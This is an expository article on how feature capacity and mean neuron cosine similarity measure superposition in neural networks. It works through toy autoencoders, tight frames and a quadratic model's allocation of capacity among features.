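# Feature capacity and neuron cosine similarity as measures of superposition in trained networks

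## What the two measures are and how they are computed

Feature capacity and the mean cosine similarity between neurons are two numbers that researchers compute from a neural network's weights to estimate superposition, the condition in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has units to hold them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. They could do this one unit at a time if each unit stood for one recognisable property, but mostly they cannot. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites the case of GPT-2, an early language model with about 307,000 units, for which the later model GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 units. Superposition is a common explanation for this, and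 because it is a claim about how directions in a space overlap, it should be detectable in the weights.

### One matrix, two directions

A network layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, W, and usually passes each result through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each result belongs to one neuron, and the number of neurons, m, is the layer's width.

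A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this clause of the formula is satisfied", but the term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and tentatively used one of them, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also use the word "neuron" only for layers where something, usually the non-linear function, distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. A word embedding has no such function, so one can apply an invertible transformation to it and undo the transformation in the weights that follow. The resulting model is identical, but the embedding's axes are completely different.

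Suppose the input arrives as a list of d feature values, f_1 to f_d. W then has m rows and d columns. Column i, written w_i, is the feature vector of feature i and holds the strength with which that feature drives each neuron. A row is a neuron weight vector and holds the strength with which one neuron responds to each feature. Before the non-linear function, the state of the layer is the sum h = f_1w_1 + … + f_dw_d. A small invented case has two neurons and three features:

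| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature capacity compares the columns of the weight matrix W, each of which is a feature's vector. Feature 3, at (1, 1), overlaps with feature 1 at (1, 0) and feature 2 at (0, 1), while features 1 and 2 are perpendicular. Their capacities are 1/2 for feature 1, 1/2 for feature 2 and 2/3 for feature 3, which total about 1.67. The neuron cosine compares the rows of W, which hold each neuron's weights. Neuron 1 has weights (1, 0, 1) and neuron 2 has (0, 1, 1), so their cosine is 0.5 (own calculations, using the formulas below). Capacity depends on WᵀW, a d-by-d table of dot products between features, and the cosine depends on WWᵀ, an m-by-m table of dot products between neurons.

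### What counts as superposition

The short definition of superposition, "more features than dimensions", does not specify what it takes for a feature to be represented. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions on a set of features. First, the features must overlap, which means that each feature's vector has a non-zero dot product with at least one other in the set. Second, they must be recoverable, which means that some decoder, a function that takes h and returns an estimate of every feature, achieves an R² of at least 1 − ε on each feature, where ε is a chosen tolerance. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Interference is the error that other active features cause through their overlapping vectors.

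Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that features can satisfy the overlap condition even when they don't outnumber the dimensions. The definition used here therefore includes the count. Superposition means that there are more features than dimensions, and that the features have overlapping vectors from which they can still be read back.

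The survey's smallest example puts two features into one neuron with the weights W = [1, −1], so that h = f_1 − f_2. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder with a ReLU interprets a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2, so it is wrong only when both features are on and cancel out. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which approaches 1 as the features become rare. The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 1/2, however rare the features are.

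With p = 0.05, the ReLU decoder reaches about 0.95, and it is fair to say that one dimension holds two features. With p = 0.5, it drops to 0, and no decoder gets above 1/2 (own calculations). The weights are the same in both cases, so whether a layer is in superposition depends on the data as well as on W. A number computed from W alone can at best measure the overlap.

### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

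A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces such neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one. But they also occur without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and both feature vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The vectors are still perpendicular, and rotating them back restores the original layer. Shi and colleagues use this case to show why the definition of superposition has to concern feature vectors and not the responses of neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the term feature capacity, draws the same contrast and sets the rotated case aside.

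The rotated case can also arise in a trained network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a network with four neurons, trained to approximate the product of two numbers x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a network can compute the product from neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that fire for either and would call them polysemantic. But the problem has two features and two dimensions, and the sum and difference are the original axes rotated by 45 degrees and stretched.

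In the rotated layer, each feature has a capacity of 1, the maximum, and the neuron cosine is 0. These values correctly indicate that there is no superposition, but they do not show that both neurons are polysemantic. The literature sometimes conflates superposition with polysemanticity. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to networks that are widened without adding weights. The paper interprets high capacity and low cosine as signs of lower polysemanticity in the text, but as signs of decreased superposition in the table captions. Only the interpretation in the captions fits the formulas.

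### Feature capacity

Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator is the squared overlap of the feature vector with itself, and the denominator is its total squared overlap with everything. For feature 3 in the table above, the dot products are 1 with feature 1, 1 with feature 2 and 2 with itself, which gives 4 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 2/3. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when a non-zero vector is perpendicular to all the others. For a feature whose vector is zero the formula is undefined, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0.

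Total capacity is the sum of C_i over all features. It is at most the rank of W, which is at most the number of neurons m, so Scherlis and colleagues describe C_i as the fraction of a dimension that a feature receives. Scaling the whole matrix or rotating all feature vectors together does not change any feature's capacity.

Elhage and colleagues had already defined a "feature dimensionality", D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)², where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by ‖w_i‖² gives ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², which is C_i, so any result about one also holds for the other.

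If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its linear readout w_i · h, as Scherlis and colleagues show. The feature itself contributes ‖w_i‖² f_i to the readout, with variance ‖w_i‖⁴. Interference from the other features brings the total variance to Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², and C_i is the ratio of the first variance to the second. Capacity therefore measures how recoverable a feature is, but only for uncorrelated features and this particular linear decoder. In the example with W = [1, −1], both features have a capacity of 1/2, which matches the score of the best linear decoder but not the 0.95 that a ReLU decoder achieves on rare features.

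Even among linear decoders, the one implicit in the formula is not always the best. For example, reading feature 1 in the table along the direction (2, −1) instead of its own vector (1, 0) lets in a little of feature 2 but suppresses much more of feature 3, which raises the score from its capacity of 1/2 to 2/3 (own calculation). Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that allows for better linear decoders. It first stretches the space until the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions, and it gives each of the three features in the table 2/3. But the total then always equals the rank of W, so it can't be used to distinguish between two layers of the same rank. They leave open which version is more useful in realistic models.

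Feature capacity is distinct from Shannon's information capacity, which is measured in bits, though informal accounts sometimes confuse the two. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity in this literature, and the information-theoretic one requires an assumption about precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R and values must differ by at least δ to be distinguishable, m neurons can hold at most m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. For two neurons with R = 1, this limit is about 15 bits at δ = 0.01 and about 22 bits at δ = 0.001 (own calculation), whereas the total feature capacity of the small matrix is 1.67 at both precisions.

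*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition using Shannon entropy. It takes each feature's share of the total activation in the data, computes the entropy H of these shares, and treats e^H as the number of neurons the features would need to avoid interference. Two equally active features give a value of 2, whether their vectors are perpendicular or exactly opposite. Their total capacity, however, is 2 when the vectors are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite (own calculation).

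### Mean neuron cosine

The cosine similarity of two neurons with weight vectors r_a and r_b is r_a · r_b / (‖r_a‖ ‖r_b‖). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The mean neuron cosine is the average over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of distinct neurons. Dividing by the lengths makes a neuron with tiny weights count as much as one with large weights. In the capacity measure, by contrast, a feature with a short vector adds little to the denominators of other features' capacities.

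The average cosine similarity can be taken over signed, absolute or squared values. Three neurons with pairwise cosines of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 have a signed mean of 0, because the positive and negative values cancel. Their mean absolute cosine is about 0.33 and their mean squared cosine about 0.17 (own calculation). Kong and colleagues use the signed version, averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. Capacity has no such ambiguity, because its formula squares every dot product.

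Cosine similarity can also be computed between feature vectors instead of neurons. The post *How much superposition is there* takes each vector's largest absolute cosine with any other vector and averages these maxima. By this measure, 16,000 features in 768 dimensions overlap more than trillions of features in over 4,000 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues mention a related choice for dot products, between summing the squared overlaps and taking only the largest overlap, which compressed sensing researchers call coherence.

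### Why researchers use them, and what each requires

A higher capacity suggests less superposition, because a feature in superposition shares its direction with others, and sharing enlarges the denominator of C_i. Elhage and colleagues treat every value strictly between 0 and 1 as superposition, with 1 for a feature that has a dimension to itself and 0 for a feature that the network has not learned. However, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) notes that a value near 0 can mean either heavy sharing or no learning at all. The total has the same problem. Deleting feature 3 from the small matrix by setting its column to zero changes the capacities to 1, 1 and 0. The total rises from 1.67 to 2 (own calculation) because there is less superposition, even though the layer now represents one fewer feature.

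A higher capacity therefore does not guarantee a better network. The same paper compared networks of width 2,000 trained on 100 and 20,000 examples of a synthetic task. Their test losses were 6.4 and 0.0000002, respectively, but the feature dimensionalities in the final layer did little to predict this difference. The paper concludes that feature dimensionality is useful for measuring superposition but is not enough to judge the quality of the features.

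Kong and colleagues reason that neurons with perpendicular weight vectors represent features more independently, so a lower average cosine indicates less entanglement. This is plausible when every feature has exactly one neuron and every neuron exactly one feature, because all rows are then perpendicular and so are all columns. Otherwise the argument is weaker, because superposition depends on overlap between columns, while the cosine measures overlap between rows. Suppose neuron 2 in the table loses its weight for feature 3. The cosine falls from 0.5 to 0, which looks like an improvement, but features 1 and 3 now both have the vector (1, 0), and no decoder could separate them in general. Total capacity also rises, to 2 (own calculations), so checking that the two measures agree would not reveal the problem.

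The two measures also have different requirements. Capacity needs a list of features and a vector for each. In toy models the experimenter has this list, having decided what the inputs mean. For most trained networks nobody has it, as Prieto and colleagues point out. The choice of list also affects the result. If features 1 and 2 in the table are really a single property that always switches on both inputs, its vector is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same as that of feature 3, and total capacity drops from 1.67 to 1 although the weights have not changed (own calculation).

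Computing the cosine requires only the weights, and the result is 0.5 under either list. Kong and colleagues could therefore also report it for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, where the underlying features are unknown. However, a cosine of 0.5 between two neurons does not alone determine how many features are in the layer, which could be three or three hundred.

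## Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They generated the input themselves, so both measures can be checked against the known features. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stored either two features with no overlap or all five with heavy overlap, depending on the data. Total capacity and the mean neuron cosine are the same in both cases.

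### The toy autoencoder

The input is a list f of d feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and then reconstructs it with the same matrix transposed:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Here b is a list of d biases. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by an importance the experimenter chooses. Because the decoder reuses W, the network reads feature i along that feature's vector, as w_i · h. The capacity formula implicitly uses the same readout.

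No non-linear function acts on h, so the hidden units are coordinates rather than neurons in the stricter sense used by Elhage and colleagues. Rotating all the feature vectors together doesn't change WᵀW, so it doesn't change any output.

The ReLU at the output makes superposition worthwhile because it makes some overlaps between feature vectors harmless. Without it, every overlap adds error, and the network does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The network's output for another feature j is then ReLU(w_j · w_i + b_j), which should be 0. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU returns 0. If it is positive but small, a slightly negative bias removes it, though it also shrinks the values of active features. As in the earlier one-neuron example, most of the remaining error comes from features that are active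 together, which is rare in sparse data.

Elhage and colleagues show how sparsity affects the representation of five features of varying importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the network represented the two most important features as perpendicular vectors and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, in which one vector is the negative of the other, and left out the least important feature. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

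Elhage and colleagues then trained larger versions of the toy model, with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features split into small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others, and their capacities clustered at a few fractions: 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling points arrange themselves on a sphere. They suspect that the tidy geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

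### The same score for two features and for five

A regular pentagon has five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.951 | 0.588 | −0.588 | −0.951 |

Feature 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.309 with each of its two neighbours and −0.809 with each of the other two features. The squares are 1, 0.095 twice and 0.655 twice, which add up to 2.5, so its capacity is 1/2.5 = 2/5. By symmetry the other four features have the same capacity, so the total is 2.

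Multiplying the two neurons' rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 0 + 0.294 − 0.476 + 0.476 − 0.294 = 0. The rows are therefore perpendicular, and since there is only one pair of neurons, the mean neuron cosine is 0.

On dense data, the network learned a layer with feature 1 at (1, 0), feature 2 at (0, 1) and zeros in the other three columns. The capacities are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which again total 2. The rows are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the cosine is again 0. With two antipodal pairs, four capacities are 1/2 and one is 0, for a total of 2, and the rows (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1, 0) are perpendicular (own calculations). As the data become sparser, the network goes from no superposition to two and a half features per dimension, but the total capacity stays at 2 and the cosine stays at 0.

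The idealised shapes in these calculations are close to what training produces. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows that the regular pentagon is a critical point of the two-dimensional model's loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stop. Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon when all five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time. Its vectors lay slightly off the unit circle because training had made the bias negative and rescaled the weights to compensate, but rescaling all the vectors by the same factor changes neither measure.

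"Toy Models of Superposition" also varied how often one of the five features was active. Once that feature became rare enough, the best solution jumped from a pentagon to two antipodal pairs, and the network stopped representing the rare feature, whose vector was now zero. Yet total feature capacity is 2 and the cosine similarity between the two neurons is 0 for both ideal shapes.

The layers do behave differently. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for features that are either on or off. It finds the largest k for which the toy decoder, with suitable biases, always identifies which features are on when at most k are. For the pentagon, k is 1. If a feature is off and both its neighbours are on, its readout is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. If it is on together with one of the vectors further round, its readout is only 1 −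 0.809 = 0.191. Any threshold low enough to detect the feature in the second case would also detect it, wrongly, in the first. The layer with two perpendicular features distinguishes every combination of those two but carries no information about the other three (own calculations).

When features take continuous values, no decoder can recover every input from the pentagon. Features 1 and 3, both at 1, add up to the vector (0.191, 0.588), which feature 2 also produces alone at 0.618. The pentagon works because inputs with two or more active features are uncommon, making up about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity (own calculations).

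### Why the total cannot tell them apart

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the capacities seemed to add up to the number of dimensions whenever the network packed its features efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can't exceed the number of dimensions and worked out exactly when the two are equal. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues give a compact version of the proof in *Spectral Superposition* (2026).

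Let M = WWᵀ, the table of dot products between neurons. It is also the sum of w_jw_jᵀ over all features, so the denominator of the capacity formula, Σ_j (w_i · w_j)², equals w_iᵀMw_i. For a non-zero feature vector, this gives

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / (w_iᵀMw_i)

Let M⁺ be the pseudoinverse of M, which reverses M on the directions that the feature vectors span and is zero on any others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (a · b)² ≤ ‖a‖²‖b‖² for any two vectors. Apply it to a = M^(1/2)w_i and b = (M⁺)^(1/2)w_i. The two square roots cancel in the product, so a · b = ‖w_i‖², and the inequality becomes

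‖w_i‖⁴ ≤ (w_iᵀMw_i)(w_iᵀM⁺w_i)

Dividing both sides by w_iᵀMw_i leaves

C_i ≤ w_iᵀM⁺w_i

The right-hand side is feature i's leverage score, a term from regression. The leverage scores of all features add up to the trace of M⁺M, the sum of its diagonal entries. Since M⁺M is the projection onto the space that the feature vectors span, its trace is the dimension of that space, which is the rank of W. Total capacity is therefore at most the rank of W, which is at most m.

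The leverage score is the same quantity as the alternative capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proposed, which always sums to the rank over all features. Ordinary capacity therefore falls short of the rank by the sum of the differences between the two measures. In the three-feature matrix from the previous section, every leverage score is 2/3 and the differences are 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so ordinary capacity totals 1.67 instead of 2 (own calculation).

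Equality in Cauchy–Schwarz requires a and b to be parallel, which happens exactly when Mw_i = λw_i for some number λ. This means w_i is an eigenvector of M, a vector that M stretches without turning. The total reaches the rank only if every non-zero feature vector is an eigenvector of M.

This condition fixes the geometry. M is symmetric, so eigenvectors with different values of λ are perpendicular. The features therefore fall into blocks, one for each λ, and features in different blocks do not overlap at all. Within a block, M acts as multiplication by λ, so the vectors are spread equally strongly over every direction of the subspace they occupy. A set of vectors with this property is a tight frame. When a single tight frame fills the whole layer, the condition is simply

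WWᵀ = λI

where I is the identity matrix. The perpendicular pair has λ = 1, the antipodal pairs have λ = 2 and the pentagon has λ = 2.5 (own calculations). All three layers are tight frames, so all three reach the maximum.

The fractions in the toy model also follow from this. If p vectors of length 1 form a tight frame in k dimensions, they share the dimensions equally and each has a capacity of k/p. This gives 1/2 for an antipodal pair (two vectors in one dimension), 2/3 for a triangle (three in two), 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four in three) and 2/5 for a pentagon (five in two). Different shapes can give the same fraction. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, a cube and a square antiprism both give 3/8, but only the antiprism appeared in training.

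A layer can also reach the maximum with several blocks. Five points in three dimensions can form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues found capacities of 2/3 for the features in the triangle and 1/2 for those in the pair, rather than a uniform 3/5. The five capacities sum to 3 (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2), the number of dimensions.

The equation WWᵀ = λI also determines the neuron cosine, because the off-diagonal entries of WWᵀ are the dot products between different neurons' weight vectors, and the equation sets them all to zero. A single tight frame therefore has the highest possible total capacity and a cosine of 0 for every pair of neurons. When the two measures agree on such a layer, both results follow from the same property of M, so their agreement is not independent evidence that superposition is low. With several blocks of different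 λ, total capacity still reaches its maximum, but the neurons' weight vectors need not be perpendicular.

### What a high total does register

A high total shows that each group of overlapping features uses its dimensions evenly, but not how many features share them or in what proportions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is the list of capacities of some tight frame. For instance, five features in two dimensions could have capacities of 1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 2. Within a tight frame, a feature's capacity is its squared length divided by λ, so features with shorter vectors get smaller shares.

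The total capacity falls below the rank when a feature vector has components along eigenvectors of M with different eigenvalues. In the three-feature matrix, M has an eigenvalue of 3 along (1, 1), where the features are concentrated, and an eigenvalue of 1 along (1, −1). Feature 3 points along (1, 1), so its capacity equals its leverage score. Features 1 and 2 lie halfway between the two directions, and each has a capacity a quarter below its leverage score.

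Ivanov and colleagues derive a limit on this loss. If the eigenvalues that a feature draws on lie between λ₁ and λ₂, its capacity falls short of its leverage score by at most a fraction ((λ₂ − λ₁)/(λ₂ + λ₁))² of that score. For eigenvalues of 1 and 3 the limit is 1/4, which features 1 and 2 reach. If the largest non-zero eigenvalue is no more than twice the smallest, the limit is 1/9, and the total capacity must be at least 8/9 (about 89%) of the rank, however many features the layer has (own calculations). A moderately uneven layer can therefore still have a total close to the maximum.

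Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, at widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The total was close to m in all of them, though slightly lower at high sparsity. The shortfall arose because some feature vectors in the sparser models were spread over several eigenvalues of M instead of belonging to one, not because of a loss of rank.

In this sweep, total capacity was therefore nearly constant for a given architecture. Sparsity is the main cause of superposition in these models, but varying it over almost its whole range hardly changed the total. The result is specific to autoencoders of this kind, and the main sweep gave every feature the same sparsity and importance. Still, one should expect a total near m from such a model by default, so it is not evidence that features have dimensions to themselves.

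### What does tell the layers apart

Three other quantities, all of which can be computed from the same matrix, separate the layers at once:

| | Two perpendicular features | Two antipodal pairs | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean neuron cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual capacities | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/5 each |
| Non-zero columns | 2 | 4 | 5 |
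| Dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖² | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

The values were calculated for this report using vectors of length 1. The row of individual capacities is the most informative, and a researcher who has computed the total already has them. A total of 2 can come from a layer that gives two features a capacity of 1 and does not represent the other three, or from a layer in which all five features share the neurons equally, with a capacity of 2/5 each.

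The number of non-zero columns shows how many features the layer represents. Comparing it with the number of dimensions directly tests the "more features than dimensions" part of the definition. Elhage and colleagues also give a more formal criterion, that a linear representation is in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible. With five columns and two rows, WᵀW is never invertible, so the layer with two perpendicular features would count as superposition unless we first remove the zero columns of the dropped features. In a trained network these columns are rarely exactly zero, so we also have to choose a cut-off.

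The dimensions-per-feature measure avoids the cut-off. Elhage and colleagues define it as m/‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In their autoencoder, a represented feature has a squared length of about 1, since otherwise the decoder would return it at the wrong size. A dropped feature has a squared length of about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. They plotted the ratio against sparsity for the model with 400 features, and it levelled off at 1 and again, over a wide range, at 1/2, where the features had formed antipodal pairs.

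This count assumes that the decoder reuses W. If the next layer has its own weights, doubling W and any biases, then halving the weights after the ReLU, leaves the output unchanged. It also divides m/‖W‖² by four (own calculation), although the network still represents the same features. Individual capacities stay the same because they do not depend on the scale of W.

Ignoring scale can also be a drawback. When the data are dense and all features matter equally, no two of the five are better to store than any other two, and the network may store two arbitrary mixtures of them. For a linear model, one equally good solution is a regular pentagon whose vectors have a squared length of 2/5 instead of 1. It recovers each feature with an R² of only 0.4, so it stores two mixtures rather than five readable features. It has the same individual capacities (2/5 each) and the same number of non-zero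 columns (five) as the full-sized pentagon, but its dimensions per feature is 1 instead of 2/5 (own calculations).

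## How a quadratic toy model divides capacity among features

Scherlis and colleagues introduced feature capacity to explain why a trained network gives some features their own dimension, makes others share dimensions, and does not represent the rest. They ask which division of the layer's m dimensions among features gives the lowest loss, and they solve this exactly for a small network whose neurons square their inputs.

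### The model and its loss

The network has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of squared features:

y = v_1f_1² + … + v_df_d²

Here v_i is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons takes the dot product of its weight vector with the features and squares it. The network adds up the results and a bias b, so its output is

ŷ = fᵀWᵀWf + b

The network could compute y exactly if it had d neurons, one for each feature, but with only m < d neurons it cannot, because WᵀW has rank at most m. The toy autoencoder in the previous section had to store and reconstruct features, whereas this network has to compute a function of them.

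Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The only other property of the data that matters is their kurtosis κ, which is then the average of f_i⁴. The kurtosis is high when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it.

Let n_i = ‖w_i‖² be the squared length of a feature vector. The error ŷ − y contains each square f_i² with coefficient n_i − v_i, and each product f_if_j with coefficient 2(w_i · w_j). These terms are uncorrelated, and the best bias cancels their average, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances. Since f_i² has variance κ − 1 and f_if_j has variance 1, the loss is

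L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum penalises wrong weights on the squares. The second penalises products of different features, which the target does not contain. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated correlations".

The second sum is where capacity comes in. By the definition of C_i, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the other features add up to n_i²/C_i − n_i². Substituting this gives

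L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i n_i²(1/C_i − 1)

The loss now depends on the weights only through each feature's capacity and squared length. It doesn't matter which features overlap with which.

### The allocation rule

Raising any C_i lowers the loss, so in the best solution the capacities sum to m, the total available. The problem is then how to divide m among the features, with no feature getting more than 1.

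When the layer's loss is at its minimum, all features that share dimensions (those with capacities strictly between 0 and 1) have the same marginal value, which is the rate at which the loss falls as a feature's capacity increases. If two of these features had different marginal values, moving a little capacity from the one with the lower value to the one with the higher value would reduce the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value is below the shared value even at a capacity of 0, and a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above the shared value at a capacity of 1.

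In the quadratic model, with the best squared length for each capacity, the marginal value is

−∂L/∂C_i = 2(n_i/C_i)² = 2[(κ − 1)v_i / ((κ − 3)C_i + 2)]²

All sharing features have the same ratio n_i/C_i, which we can call λ. It is the same λ as in a tight frame. For κ above 3, solving for C_i gives

C_i = ((κ − 1)v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

with negative results replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ is the one that makes the capacities add up to m.

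Take five features with importances 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1, two neurons, and a kurtosis of 9. The solution has λ = 6, so the common marginal value is 2 × 6² = 72 (own calculations):

| Importance v_i | Marginal value at C_i = 0 | Marginal value at C_i = 1 | Capacity C_i | Squared length n_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 128 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 512 | 32 | 5/9 | 10/3 |
| 3 | 288 | 18 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 1/9 | 2/3 |
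| 1 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The most important feature gets a full dimension to itself because its marginal value is still 128 per unit of capacity at that point. The least important feature gets no capacity because its marginal value starts at 32. The other three get capacities of 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, where their marginal values have all fallen to 72. These three features share one dimension, so their vectors lie along the same line. The loss is about 75, compared with 112 if the network represented only the two most important features, with one neuron each (own calculations).

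Scherlis and colleagues first solved for the capacities and lengths, then checked whether any matrix has them. One does, because some tight frame has the capacities that the sharing features need, and its squared lengths follow the same rule, n_i = λC_i.

The general argument about marginal values requires only that extra capacity never raises the loss and that each allocation within the limits can be realised by some matrix. It doesn't depend on the formula for C_i, so another definition of capacity with these properties would lead to the same rule. The threshold of 3, however, comes from the quadratic loss.

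### Why the threshold is a kurtosis of 3

The term (κ − 3)C_i in the marginal value determines whether it is better to share capacity among features. If κ is above 3, the marginal value falls as a feature gains capacity, which favours spreading capacity over several features. If κ is below 3, the marginal value rises, so it is better to represent one feature fully than two partially. The m most important features then get one dimension each, and the others get none.

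When the kurtosis is exactly 3, as it is for a Gaussian distribution, the two sums in the loss have equal weight. The loss is then twice the sum of squared differences between the entries of WᵀW and those of the diagonal matrix of importances. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank m keeps the m largest importances and sets the rest to zero. If all importances are equal, many matrices are equally close, and every division of the m dimensions among the features gives the same loss.

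*Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) treats quadratic networks in general as this kind of matrix approximation, in which the data distribution determines the distance measure. It finds that non-Gaussian distributions can produce exponentially many critical points. The allocation rule describes only the critical point with the lowest loss, which training may or may not reach.

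Sparse features exceed the threshold because sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is non-zero with probability p and its non-zero values average zero, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of those values divided by p. Values spread uniformly around zero have a kurtosis of 9/5, so the feature's kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when the feature is active less than 60% of the time. The example above, with κ = 9, corresponds to features active 20% of the time. If a feature is +1 or −1 when active, its kurtosis is 1/p, so it exceeds 3 only when active less than a third of the time. A Laplace distribution has a kurtosis of 6, so it exceeds the threshold without any sparsity (own calculations).

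A wrong weight on a product f_if_j adds error only when both features are active, while a wrong weight on f_i² adds error whenever feature i is active. At a fixed variance, making features sparser raises the loss from a wrong weight on a square, κ − 1, but doesn't change the loss from a wrong weight on a product. When features are sparse enough, the model can therefore lower its total loss by allowing some interference to get better weights on more of the squares.

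### The phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues mapped the result for six features in three neurons. Five features have an importance of 1, and the sixth has an importance V that they varied along with the sparsity. Their formulas for the boundaries give the following values for uniformly distributed features (own calculations):

| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | Kurtosis | Sixth feature ignored if V is at most | Own dimension if V is at least |
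|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 1% | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

When features are active at least 60% of the time, the sixth feature jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as V passes 1. When features are sparser, its capacity rises continuously between the two boundaries. The lower boundary approaches zero as sparsity increases, so almost any feature gets some capacity. The upper boundary never exceeds 2.5, so a feature 2.5 times as important as the others always has its own dimension.

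Trained networks reproduced this diagram. Its general shape stayed the same when Scherlis and colleagues replaced the square function, in both the target and the network, with a ReLU or with GeLU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. They also computed diagrams for the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, where the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, presumably because the feature formed an antipodal pair with another. When the autoencoder had six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This did not happen in the quadratic model or in the autoencoder with six features in five dimensions.

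### Large and small blocks

The two models also arrange their features differently. As the previous section showed, a layer whose total capacity equals m splits into perpendicular blocks, each a tight frame, which Scherlis and colleagues call a block-semi-orthogonal structure. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions are in a single large block, while the ReLU autoencoder often has many small blocks.

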